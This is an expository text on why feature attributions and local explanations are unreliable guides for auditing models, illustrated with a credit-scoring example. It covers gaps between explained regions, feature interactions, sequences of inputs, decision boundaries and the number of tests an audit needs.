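A theorem about the worst case does not show that attributions usually mislead. A trained network might rarely behave like f or g, and someone relying on its SHAP values might still be right most of the time.

Even in a simple family of models, however, the sign of an attribution can be a poor guide to the direction of the effect. Suppose a model's output is ax + bx², where x is again equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. At x = 0, the SHAP value is −b/3 and the slope is a, so their signs disagree half the time. At x = 0.5, they disagree about 30 per cent of the time.

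Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have also seen many failures in practice, and a recent example comes from language models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examines a small trained module that edits a model's internal values. The researchers used an attribution method named RelP to estimate how much each part of an edit mattered, then removed parts and measured the effect. For each response, they calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.18 for a Gemma 4 model and 0.16 for a model from DeepSeek. Integrated Gradients did better on the same test, so the result depends on the attribution method. These attributions concern internal edits rather than input features, so they are only indirect evidence about a credit model.

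Attributions can also differ between models that perform equally well. The study *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms and differ only in the random seed used for training. It reports that all of them performed well, but that their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task where few parts of the signal should matter. Similar accuracy does not prove that the networks compute the same function, so some of the differences between maps may reflect real differences between the networks. But a doctor who looked at one network's map would have little reason to expect another network to highlight the same part of the heartbeat.

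Features that carry nearly the same information make this instability worse. If income and monthly bank deposits rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another a model that relies mostly on deposits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of the features from a single model can be faithful to that model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable ranking, but it leaves similar features tied. The averaged ranking is also less useful to an auditor because it no longer describes the one model the lender uses.

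### One number per feature hides combinations

Some models respond to combinations of features. Suppose one lender's score is income × savings, and another's is (income + savings) / 2. An applicant has the maximum value of 1 for both features, and SHAP compares them with someone who has 0 for both. Both lenders give the applicant a score of 1, and in each case SHAP attributes 0.5 to income and 0.5 to savings. But if their savings fall to 0, the first lender's score drops to 0 and the second's only to 0.5.

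No other pair of scores would have worked for the first lender either. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a list of scores predicts the effect of adding features to an empty input. For each subset of features, it compares the actual change in output with the sum of the subset's scores, then adds up the errors. If the scores for income and savings are a and b, the total error for the first lender is |a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|, which is at least 1 for any a and b. A single score of 1 that counts only when both features are present reduces the error to zero.

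You et al. prove a lower bound on this error for a family of polynomials made of two overlapping products. In their calculations, the bound grew exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that scoring groups of features can eliminate the error for any polynomial, using at most one group per term. The right groups are hard to find. You et al. train a network to choose them for each input, but an auditor who receives only attributions for single features cannot reconstruct the groups.

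A feature can therefore matter even if its attribution is small or zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a model with two features in which the first alone determines whether the output stays close to its original value. Its SHAP scores are still misleading about which feature is relevant.

### When gradients and attributions are reliable

Attributions reveal much more about a model when it is close to linear. For a model β₀ + Σ β_j x_j, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP value of feature j as β_j(x_j − μ_j), where μ_j is the feature's average. An auditor who knows that the model is linear, and knows the averages, can recover each weight exactly by dividing the SHAP value by x_j − μ_j, as long as the applicant's value for that feature is not average. One output then gives β₀, so a single explanation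 and that output determine the whole model.

Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's SHAP value does not show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose income has a weight of 0.5 and an average of 0.6. An applicant with an income of 0.4 gets a SHAP value of −0.1, although a higher income would raise their score. An applicant with an income of 0.8 gets 0.1 from the same weight. If the auditor's 10,000 explanations were SHAP values, the auditor could not answer the regulator's question by counting the negative ones for income.

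Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the linear case to models that curve slightly. They assume that the method is complete and linear, that it assigns zero to features that don't affect the model's output, and that small changes in the model don't change its attributions too much. The attributions then equal the gradient multiplied by x − x′, plus an error that is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. The functions f and g have sharp corners, where the slope changes abruptly, so this bound does not limit the error for them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard the result as a criticism of the usual requirements, because methods that look different will tend to give similar attributions on nearly linear models.

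In the example, gradients can answer the question that SHAP cannot. At x = 0, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so the gradient shows which model rises as x increases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly predict a model's response if the change in the input is small enough, but how small depends on the model. For f and g, the gradient gives the right direction for any increase up to slightly more than 0.5, whereas for the wiggly income score it fails after about 0.002. The explanation does not include this distance, so the auditor needs separate information about how quickly the slope can change.

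Often the simplest solution is to evaluate the model directly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once someone has defined the question precisely, doing this repeatedly can work better than elaborate attribution methods. For the example pair, one evaluation at x = 0.1 is enough, because f gives 0.1 and g gives −0.1.

In the credit case, the auditor could ask the lender to rerun all 10,000 applications with slightly higher incomes and report any score that falls. This would take one extra evaluation per applicant for each increase tested, whereas an exact SHAP calculation with ten features requires an average output for each of 1,024 feature subsets, for every applicant. Direct queries test only what the auditor chose to check, and only at the incomes tested, but they show how the model actually responds to a higher income, which an attribution does not.

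## Checking that the regions cover every possible input

Local explanations and direct queries describe a model only at the inputs they cover. Exact agreement within each region determines what the whole model does only if every possible input lies in some region. A collection of regions can look complete but miss inputs between regions, unusual combinations of features, or sequences that mix inputs from different regions.

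### Gaps between regions

Suppose each of the auditor's 10,000 explanations is exact for every applicant whose features are all within 0.1 of the explained applicant's. Each region is then a box that spans 0.2 of each feature's range. With one feature, five boxes could cover the whole range. With ten features, each box has a volume of 0.2¹⁰, about one ten-millionth of the cube of possible inputs, so 10,000 boxes fill at most about 0.1 per cent of the cube, and less if they overlap or extend outside it. If the explanations are exact only within 0.05, the boxes fill at most a millionth of the cube.

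Placing the boxes more carefully would not close the gaps. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible applicants whose features are all 0, 0.5 or 1. Any two of them differ by at least 0.5 in some feature, so a box narrower than 0.5 can contain only one. Covering the cube with such boxes would therefore take at least 59,049 boxes. To cover it with 10,000, the auditor would need boxes that span at least half the range of every feature, and a simple rule is much less likely to be accurate over a region that large.

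Two models that agree in every box can differ by any amount in the gaps, unless the auditor knows something else about the model, such as how steeply its score can change. In the regulator's question about income, a rise of 0.3 takes the applicant out of their own box, so the rule for that box no longer applies. The auditor can rule out a fall in the score only if other regions contain the applicant's new position.

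However, volume is a poor guide to how many real applicants the boxes miss, because applicants are not spread evenly through the cube. In the extreme case where all ten features rise and fall together, every applicant could lie on the line from all zeros to all ones. Five boxes could then cover every applicant while filling about 0.00005 per cent of the cube.

Seppäläinen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring coverage as a share of records rather than of volume. On the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to test income predictions, a single linear formula was accurate enough for about 60 per cent of the records, and their sets of local formulas were accurate enough for more. But their method gives each new record the formula of the nearest known record, however far away it is. High coverage is therefore evidence about people who resemble those in the data.

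Some of the uncovered volume contains no possible applicants. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, took 250 Adult records and generated 5,000 neighbours for each by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73 per cent of the neighbours were impossible, with values such as a negative capital gain or more than 168 working hours in a week. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Most people in the data have no capital gains or losses, so symmetrical noise makes each of these two figures negative about half the time, and at least one of them negative about three-quarters of the time.

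Burger distinguishes impossible inputs like these from inputs that are merely unusual. The auditor can ignore a gap that contains only impossible inputs. A gap that contains unusual but possible applicants matters if the regulator asks about every possible applicant, if the lender starts serving a new group of customers, or if applicants can adjust their answers to get a better result from the model. It matters less if the question is only about the average applicant in the current population.

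A region can also have a gap in the middle if the rule is inaccurate near the input it is supposed to explain. In another of Burger's experiments, with two features and 50 inputs near a classifier's decision boundary, the average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 of the explained input. Only about 4 per cent of the neighbourhood's points fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. The auditor should therefore ask for the error close to the applicant as well as the average for the box.

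### Combinations of features

Tests can include every value of every feature and still miss most of the space. For example, suppose two models take features x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. The first always outputs 0, and the second outputs x1·x2. The output might be a penalty on a loan applicant's score, where x1 measures how recently they changed jobs and x2 measures how much they want to borrow.

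An auditor who starts at (0, 0) and raises one feature at a time gets 0 from both models on every test, because x1·x2 is 0 whenever either feature is 0. At (1, 1), the second model outputs 1. The tests covered the full range of both features, but only along two edges of the square.

Starting elsewhere does not solve the problem in general, because every starting point has a product that one-at-a-time tests cannot detect. From (0.5, 0.5), the auditor would notice that x1·x2 changes but would miss 4(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5), which is 0 whenever either feature is 0.5 and, like x1·x2, reaches 1 at (1, 1).

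*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows how little of the input space a modeller covers by changing one feature at a time. It uses a geometric argument from an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If each test starts at the centre of a cube and changes one feature, every test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. This ball fills about half the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25 per cent of it in ten, where the tests cover only ten lines within the ball.

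Tests that vary one feature at a time are enough if the model is linear, because each feature then has the same effect everywhere. They are also enough if the model is a sum of one-feature functions and the modeller sweeps the full range of each feature. People often use these tests without knowing whether either condition holds. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers that analysed how models respond to their inputs. About a third varied one factor at a time, but the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of the papers.

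Failures that appear only when changes to the input are combined are common in some current AI models. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about images. They damaged the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 tests per question that changed only the image or only the text, and 400 that changed both. In one case, a slight blur and a few wrong characters each left the answer as "black", but together they changed it to "brown".

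The two Qwen models failed at least one combination on 26 to 29 per cent of the questions where they had passed the undamaged test and all 40 single tests. They failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual combination tests on these questions, so an average over all the tests would have made them look almost perfect. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again, so random variation explains little of the result.

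Testing only the most extreme combinations also missed failures. Of the questions that also passed the 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11 to 14 per cent failed a combination involving a weaker change. An auditor who tests only applicants with the highest and lowest values of every feature could likewise miss problems at values in between.

Software engineers can test combinations with fewer tests by using a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of features of a chosen size. According to *FairSense* (2025), 12 tests can include every pair of values for ten yes/no parameters, whereas testing every possible setting would take 1,024.

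Tests that include every pair of feature values can still miss a combination of three. With three yes/no features, the inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 include all four combinations of values for every pair of features. The function x1·x2·x3 differs from a model that always outputs 0 only at 111, so both output 0 on all four inputs.

The number of features the auditor should test together depends on how many a failure typically involves. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency, reports that most software failures involve one or two factors and nearly all involve at most six. In several of the studies it describes, testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

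It is less clear whether this pattern holds for learned models. In Wan and Wang's experiment, arrays of 25 tests that included every pair of settings found only 53 to 57 per cent of the affected Qwen questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65 to 68 per cent with the same number of tests, and ordering the tests by other models' past failures found about 80 per cent. The arrays treated the type and strength of each change as separate factors, so a failure that needed a particular blur together with a particular typing error could involve four factors.

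The same problem arises when researchers test a network's internal parts one at a time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences about John and Mary. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, contribute heavily to choosing the right name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

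A perfect backup behaves like one factor in x1·x2. Removing either a perfect backup or an irrelevant part from the intact network changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can look identical in every measurement of the individual part in that network. They therefore measured each head's effect with and without the main heads, and ranked the heads by how much the effect increased when the main heads were removed. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. An auditor can apply the same idea by repeating the income test with high and low values of the other features.

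*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of changing several components together equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. Tests of individual components omit these interaction terms, of which there are 1,013 for ten components. Many may be zero, but the individual tests cannot show which. The terms can also have opposite signs. In GPT-2 small, replacing the values of all 144 heads did less harm than replacing those of only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

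### Sequences of inputs

If a model has memory, regions can cover every state and every input and still miss sequences. Wang shows this with a machine that has two states, s1 and s2, and two inputs, a and b. In the lender's monthly review, input a could stand for a payment and input b for a missed payment, and the machine could output 0 to keep the customer's credit limit or 1 to cut it.

Wang describes the rival explanation only by its behaviour. The following version, with states t0 and t1, behaves as required when the first machine starts in s1:

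| Machine and state | If the input is a | If the input is b |
|---|---|---|
| First machine, s1 | output 0, stay in s1 | output 0, go to s2 |
| First machine, s2 | output 1, go to s1 | output 1, stay in s2 |
| Second machine, t0 | output 0, go to t1 | output 0, go to t1 |
| Second machine, t1 | output 0, stay in t1 | output 1, stay in t1 |

The first machine outputs 1 when the previous input was b, so it cuts the limit a month after a missed payment. The second always outputs 0 in the first month. After that, it outputs 1 when the current input is b, so it cuts the limit in the same month as the missed payment.

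Starting from s1 and t0, they produce these outputs:

| Inputs | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 000 | 000 |
| bbb | 011 | 011 |
| ab | 00 | 01 |
| ba | 01 | 00 |

We can divide the inputs into two regions, {a} and {b}, each including both of the first machine's states. In the region {a}, the only sequences to test are a, aa, aaa and so on, and both machines always output 0. In the region {b}, both output 0 once and then always 1. An auditor who only had records of customers who always or never paid would find no difference between the machines. But if a customer pays and then misses a payment, the first machine keeps the limit in the second month and the second machine cuts it.

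The comparison is complete only if the machines also agree when the first one starts in s2. This requires adding a state, u0, to the second machine. State u0 outputs 1 for either input and then moves to t1. Starting from s2 and u0, both machines give 100 on aaa and 111 on bbb. On ab, the first gives 10 and the second gives 11.

These regions form a cover in Wang's sense, which requires every pair of a state and an input to lie together in some region. This is stricter than covering the states and the inputs separately, and it would have revealed the gap in the x1·x2 example. It is still not enough here because each region contains only the input a or only the input b, so no region includes a sequence in which b follows a, and the regions together include only two of the 1,024 sequences of ten inputs.

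The second machine always gives the right next output if someone resets it each month, to t0 when the first machine is in s1 and to u0 when it is in s2. It goes wrong only when it continues from its own state. Wang's definition permits this because an explanation may translate the state before a step differently from the state after it. An auditor who checks only one-month-ahead predictions, resetting the second machine each time, would therefore miss the error.

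Wang fixes this by requiring every region to contain every kind of input that the judge distinguishes. The auditor could instead divide this machine by state, with one region for s1 and another for s2, and allow both inputs in each. The tests for s1 would then include the sequence ab, where the outputs 00 and 01 reveal the difference. Under Wang's requirement, each region is compared on the same sequences as the whole, so agreement in every region implies agreement overall.

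### Conversations with several turns

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives questions, complaints and refund requests, and the bank tests it with a separate set of conversations for each kind of message. If the judge distinguishes the three kinds, Wang's requirement means that every set has to include all of them, in different orders. A conversation of six messages has 729 possible sequences of kinds, and only three of these contain a single kind.

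The bank can still divide the work by product or by the customer's previous history, as long as each team sends every kind of message. The teams do not need to try every possible wording if the chatbot treats messages of the same kind alike, but this is a strong assumption about a language model. Even with every kind of message present, Wang's theorem requires agreement on sequences of every length, which no finite set of conversations can check directly.

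One can also treat a chatbot as a function without memory whose input is the whole conversation so far. The two-line proof for ordinary functions then applies, but the regions must contain every possible conversation. If each region contains only conversations with one kind of message, the regions miss conversations that mix kinds.

Experiments show that the way information is spread across a conversation affects a language model's answer. *TurnFlow* (2026) took tasks that models consistently failed over several turns and put the same facts and constraints into a single prompt, which made a substantial proportion of the tasks solvable. In some of the failures, a model first detected that a plan exceeded the available capacity, then complied with increasingly large requests until it produced the plan anyway. When all the requests were in one prompt, the model was more likely to detect the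 problem.

*TurnWise* (2026) also compares answers in longer conversations with answers to equivalent single prompts, and reports that training on artificial conversations narrows the gap in quality by up to 12 per cent. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) builds its tests around six causes of failure that reviewers identified in real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. These studies give testers good reason to expect that results from single prompts will not carry over to conversations, although they don't compare pairs of models that agree on every unmixed conversation, as Wang's example does.

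### Boundaries between decisions

Regions that cover almost every input may still leave out the boundary between two decisions. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income is at least as high as their debt. An applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.4 lies inside a small box where the lender approves everyone. No such box exists around an applicant whose income and debt are both 0.5, because every box around them, however small, includes people the lender refuses.

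*The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) develops a theory of rule-based explanations that allows for such exceptions. An explanation of an input is a region with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains the input and throughout which the classifier gives the same answer. Mullins requires that every input lie in some region of the chosen shape, and that for every point where two regions overlap, some region contains that point and lies inside the overlap. These are the conditions for the regions to generate a topology, a collection of "open" sets built by joining regions.

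A classifier is explainable in this theory if every input has an explanation, except for edge cases. Mullins proves that this holds exactly when, for each answer, the inputs that receive it consist of an open set plus edge cases. The lender's rule qualifies because its only edge cases lie on the line where income equals debt. A classifier that returns 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones does not qualify, because every interval contains both kinds of number.

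The edge cases must be small in two senses. They must be null, meaning that they have zero volume or zero probability, depending on how one measures size. They must also be meagre, meaning that they form a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every region contains a smaller region that avoids the set entirely.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Mullins notes that one can split the number line into a meagre set and a null set, so a set can be small in one sense and contain nearly everything in the other. If the auditor measures a region's size by the share of real applicants it contains, a box that no applicant enters is null but not meagre.

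Whether the edge cases matter for comparing two models depends on whether the models are continuous. A set is dense if every open region, however small, contains some of its points. If two continuous models f and h agree on a dense set, they agree everywhere. If they differed at some input x, then by continuity they would differ throughout a small region around x. This is impossible because that region contains a point of the dense set, where f and h agree.

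Classifiers that jump between answers can agree on a dense open set and still differ elsewhere. If one lender approves incomes of 0.5 or more and another approves only incomes above 0.5, they disagree only at exactly 0.5. This boundary has zero volume, but many real applicants could lie on it if the lender rounds incomes to the nearest thousand pounds. If the classifiers' scores are continuous, an auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the scores instead, because scores that agree on both sides of the boundary must also agree on it. This does not work for decision trees, because their scores also jump.

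A dense open set can also have a very small volume. We can list the points of the cube whose features are all fractions and put a box around each, giving the first box 1/2 of 0.1 per cent of the cube's volume, the second 1/4 of that 0.1 per cent, the third 1/8, and so on. Together the boxes fill at most 0.1 per cent of the cube, about as much as the auditor's 10,000 boxes, but every open region overlaps some of them. Continuous models that agree in all these boxes therefore agree everywhere, whereas classifiers whose output jumps could disagree on the remaining 99.9 per cent. Agreement in the auditor's boxes does not guarantee agreement everywhere, even for continuous models, because a finite number of boxes that leaves any of the cube uncovered leaves a whole open region uncovered.

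Mullins conjectures that classifiers used in practice are explainable in this sense, and proves that combining explainable classifiers by majority vote produces another explainable classifier. The theory guarantees that explanations exist, but not that they cover regions of a useful size. It also requires each rule to hold without exception, whereas the region of an anchor with 95 per cent precision can contain scattered inputs that get a different answer.

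The regions have to shrink near a boundary. If an auditor divides the square of possible incomes and debts into 100 equal boxes, the line where income equals debt passes through ten of them. No single answer is right throughout any of those ten boxes, so 10 per cent of the square remains unexplained. Using 10,000 boxes reduces this to 1 per cent. Covering everything except the line itself would take infinitely many ever smaller boxes.

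## Working out how many tests are needed

Even if the auditor's regions covered every possible applicant, the auditor could test each rule against the model at only a limited number of points. If these tests find no difference, the conclusion the auditor can draw depends on how many tests there were, how the auditor chose them and how many fell in each region.

### The chance of missing a difference

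Suppose two credit models give different scores to a share p of applicants. They give a randomly chosen applicant the same score with probability 1 − p, so n independent random tests find no difference with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of applicants scored differently | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 299 |
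| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 per cent | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 99 per cent | 2,995,731 |

The number of tests in the last column is always close to 3/p. If an auditor runs n random tests and finds no difference, they can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests this limit is 3 in 10,000, so a lender that handles a million applications a year could still score up to 300 of them differently. The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the tests at random from the population the regulator cares about.

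It also treats the population as a whole. An auditor who wants to check every region separately will have far fewer tests for each one. Suppose 10,000 regions do not overlap and each contains an equal share of applicants. After 10,000 random tests, about 3,700 regions would contain no test. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing that one particular rule is wrong for 1 per cent of its region, the auditor needs 299 tests in that region, or about 3 million across all regions. If many rules have such errors and the auditor wants a 95 per cent chance of catching all of them, the total rises to about 12 million.

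### Good averages and large errors

More tests do not help if the auditor looks only at the average error. Suppose a rule matches the model exactly except in one ten-thousandth of its region, where it is wrong by 0.5. The root mean squared error is √(0.25 × 0.0001), or 0.005, which looks excellent for a score between 0 and 1. About five of 50,000 random test points would fall in the bad area, but they would barely affect the average. The auditor should therefore also ask for the largest error found. An area this small can still matter, because in ten dimensions it can span 40 per cent of the region's range in every feature.

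Trained networks show the same pattern. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network to copy a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 random samples. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as big.

They then asked how many evaluations of an unknown network are needed to reproduce it accurately at every input. Their theorem concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and coefficients no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 everywhere would take more evaluations than there are atoms in the universe. If only the average squared error has to be small, the number needed grows much more slowly, as a polynomial in the number of inputs.

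The proof uses networks that output 0 everywhere except for a small bump. The bump can be anywhere, and any list of test points leaves a gap large enough to contain one. Someone who gets 0 on every test therefore cannot tell whether the network has a bump. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because those results are all 0.

The minimum number of tests depends on the accuracy an auditor requires. For networks the size of a small credit model, with ten inputs, three layers of up to 30 units and coefficients no larger than 1, the theorem gives a minimum of 60¹⁰ evaluations, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, for an error below 1/1024. The minimum falls to about 48 million for an error below 0.01. For an error below 0.1, the formula gives less than one evaluation, so it sets no useful limit. An auditor who wants to rule out only large errors may therefore need far fewer tests than the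 headline result suggests.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every method of reproducing networks does badly on at least one network, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical networks are as hard to reproduce. They trained networks to copy other networks that had random coefficients, using up to 100,000 samples, and found a clear gap between the average and largest errors. In an example with 100 samples, the largest error was about ten times the average because the original network had narrow spikes between the sampled points.

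### Checking explanations that repeat

Some auditors may be unable to choose their own test points and have only a set of applicants with the decisions and explanations they received. Dasgupta and colleagues proposed two measures that these auditors could estimate. Consistency is the probability that two people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that someone to whom an explanation applies gets the decision it was used to justify, even if that person received a different explanation. For an anchor, sufficiency equals precision.

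LIME can fail the consistency test. In one example, a model's output depends on whether its two features have the same sign. The model classified the inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) differently, but LIME gave them identical explanations, with a weight of 0.44 on the second feature and none on the first.

To estimate consistency, the auditor takes each person in the sample, finds the others with the same explanation and calculates the share who got the same decision. The estimate is the average of these shares. Anyone whose explanation is unique in the sample counts as zero, so the estimate is too low when explanations rarely repeat.

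Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on decision trees that served as their own explanations, with one explanation per leaf, so the true consistency was 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. Their general formula requires far more samples. It guarantees a mean squared error of at most ε if the sample size is at least the number of possible explanations times (12/ε) log(3/ε), which is about 14 million samples for the same tree and accuracy.

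If every explanation is unique, no finite sample is large enough to measure consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explanation methods to show this. The first gives every input its own explanation and is perfectly consistent. The second gives each explanation to exactly two inputs, which the model classifies differently, so its consistency is only 0.5. With probability 1, a finite sample from an infinite population doesn't include both members of any pair, so an auditor can't tell the two methods apart.

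SHAP values have this problem in practice. Because SHAP is complete, two people with identical SHAP values must have the same output, so its consistency is perfect in theory. But on the Adult census data, 98 per cent of the SHAP explanations in the sample were unique, and the estimated consistency was 0.02. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left it at 0, and the best alternative reached only 0.35. Rounding also means that the auditor is testing the rounded explanations rather than the originals.

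Researchers still use these measures where explanations have a clear scope. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules, because measuring it requires finding other samples that satisfy the explanation.

### What the auditor estimates when explanations have regions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use regions so that the auditor does not need repeated explanations. The auditor can test an explanation on anyone inside its region, whatever explanation that person received.

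The local loss is the probability that a rule gives the wrong decision inside its region. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10 per cent, at which a local loss becomes unacceptable. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

Averaging the local losses would hide the difference between rules that are all slightly wrong and rules that are often wrong for a few applicants. Suppose each of one lender's rules is wrong for 5 per cent of its region, while another lender's rules are perfect for 90 per cent of applicants and wrong half the time for the rest. The average local loss is 5 per cent for both. With γ at 10 per cent, the explainability loss is zero for the first lender and 10 per cent for the second.

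The auditor estimates the explainability loss from the decisions and explanations for n randomly drawn applicants. An error of up to ε₂ in this estimate is acceptable, and so is misclassifying a rule whose local loss is within a fraction ε₁ of the threshold.

### Why small regions need so much data

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the data needed grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the locality, the smallest share of applicants in any explanation's region. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. For some constants c₀ and c₁, no auditing method is reliable if

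n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

More precisely, for every auditing method there is a classifier and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the method's estimate falls outside the tolerances at least a third of the time. This holds even if every region is a box and every rule is a constant such as "approve". The theorem requires small tolerances, an even smaller λ, and data not concentrated on single points.

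In the credit example, if applicants were spread evenly through the cube, a box spanning 0.2 of each feature's range would contain about one applicant in ten million. With both tolerances at 0.01, the constants in the proof imply that no method is reliable for every lender when the auditor has fewer than about 100,000 applicants, and this auditor has 10,000.

With too few tests per region, different kinds of lender produce the same evidence. Suppose every region contains the same share of applicants, and no region contains more than one test. Each of lender A's rules is wrong for 10 per cent of the applicants in its region. Half of lender B's rules are perfect, and each of the others is wrong for 20 per cent of the applicants in its region. For both lenders, each test has a 10 per cent chance of finding an error, so the results cannot distinguish them, no matter how many regions the auditor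 tests. But with γ at 15 per cent, the explainability loss is zero for lender A and 50 per cent for lender B.

Two tests in the same region would help, because the chance that both find an error is 1 per cent for lender A and 2 per cent for lender B. However, some other lenders would still look alike. Suppose lender C's rules have error rates of 1, 5 and 6 per cent in equal proportions, and lender D's have error rates of 2, 3 and 7 per cent. Each set of rates adds up to 12, and its squares add up to 62, so one or two tests per region would give the same pattern of results for both lenders. Yet two-thirds of lender C's rules are wrong more than 4 per cent of the time, compared with one-third of lender D's.

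Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct longer lists that match in the same way for larger numbers of tests. They divide the data into boxes, give each box an error rate from one of two such lists, and scatter the errors at random within the box. If the sample is too small, it is very unlikely that any box contains enough tests to show which list the error rates came from.

### How much data is enough

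They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a sample of about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) applicants is enough for a reliable estimate. This upper bound also grows in proportion to 1/λ, and the lower bound approaches the same rate as the tolerances shrink.

The procedure behind this bound divides the applicants into two random samples. One supplies the explanations to check, and the other supplies the test points. For each explanation, the auditor:

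- finds the test points that fall inside its region;
- skips the explanation if there are too few;
- otherwise calculates the share of those points for which the rule gives the wrong decision.

The auditor's estimate is the share of the checked explanations for which this error rate is above γ.

By an ordinary margin-of-error calculation, an auditor needs about 3,500 test points per region to distinguish a local loss of 9 per cent from one of 11 per cent. The more cautious formula in the proof gives about 52,000 if the auditor also wants an ε₂ of 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success. To expect 3,500 test points in a region, the auditor would have to draw 35,000 applicants if the region contains one applicant in ten, and 35 billion if it contains one in ten million.

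### Three spheres

Larger regions would help, but simple rules may not fit them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three spheres that share a centre, one with a radius of 1, one slightly larger and one slightly smaller. An input is equally likely to lie on any of them. The classifier returns −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. Each explanation is a ball and a linear rule, which returns +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other.

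A ball that holds a substantial share of the data contains similar amounts of all three spheres. Always answering +1 in such a ball is wrong about a third of the time, and a flat boundary cannot do much better because the spheres curve away from it. In 20 dimensions, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about 0.0000007, so a flat surface that touches the middle sphere crosses the outer one only about 0.001 from the point of contact.

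The theorem applies when the number of dimensions, d, is at least five. For any point on the outer sphere, either the explanation has a local loss of at least 1/6 or its ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For d = 10, this bound is about 1 in 20,000, so a sample of 10,000 would average at most about half a point in the ball. For d = 20, it is about 1 in 1.2 billion, so the auditor would have to draw more than a billion inputs to expect one in the ball.

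These data are artificial, and the difficulty depends on the kind of rule. A rule that returned −1 only for inputs at distance 1 from the centre would describe this classifier exactly on all the data. The theorem therefore shows that linear explanations can be extremely local even for a simple classifier, but not that every explanation must be. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect typical explanations of image classifiers to be extremely local too, although they did not measure this. They consider anchors easier to audit on tables with few features, because the method looks for rules that apply to as many inputs as possible.

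### Region size and fitting the rules

Region size also affects how well the rules work on new data. Some methods fit all their local rules to one set of real examples, giving more weight to those near the point being explained. Nagarajan and Li (2021) explain in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* that if the regions are tiny, each rule depends on very few examples and will not fit other points nearby.

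The article summarises *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, a paper of the same title in which Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) measure this effect. They take a real input x, choose a random point x′ near it, and record the squared error when the rule made for x′ predicts the model's output at x. The average of these errors is called the mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, and lower values are better. Because x is a real input, a rule does not score better for fitting the model on unrealistic data.

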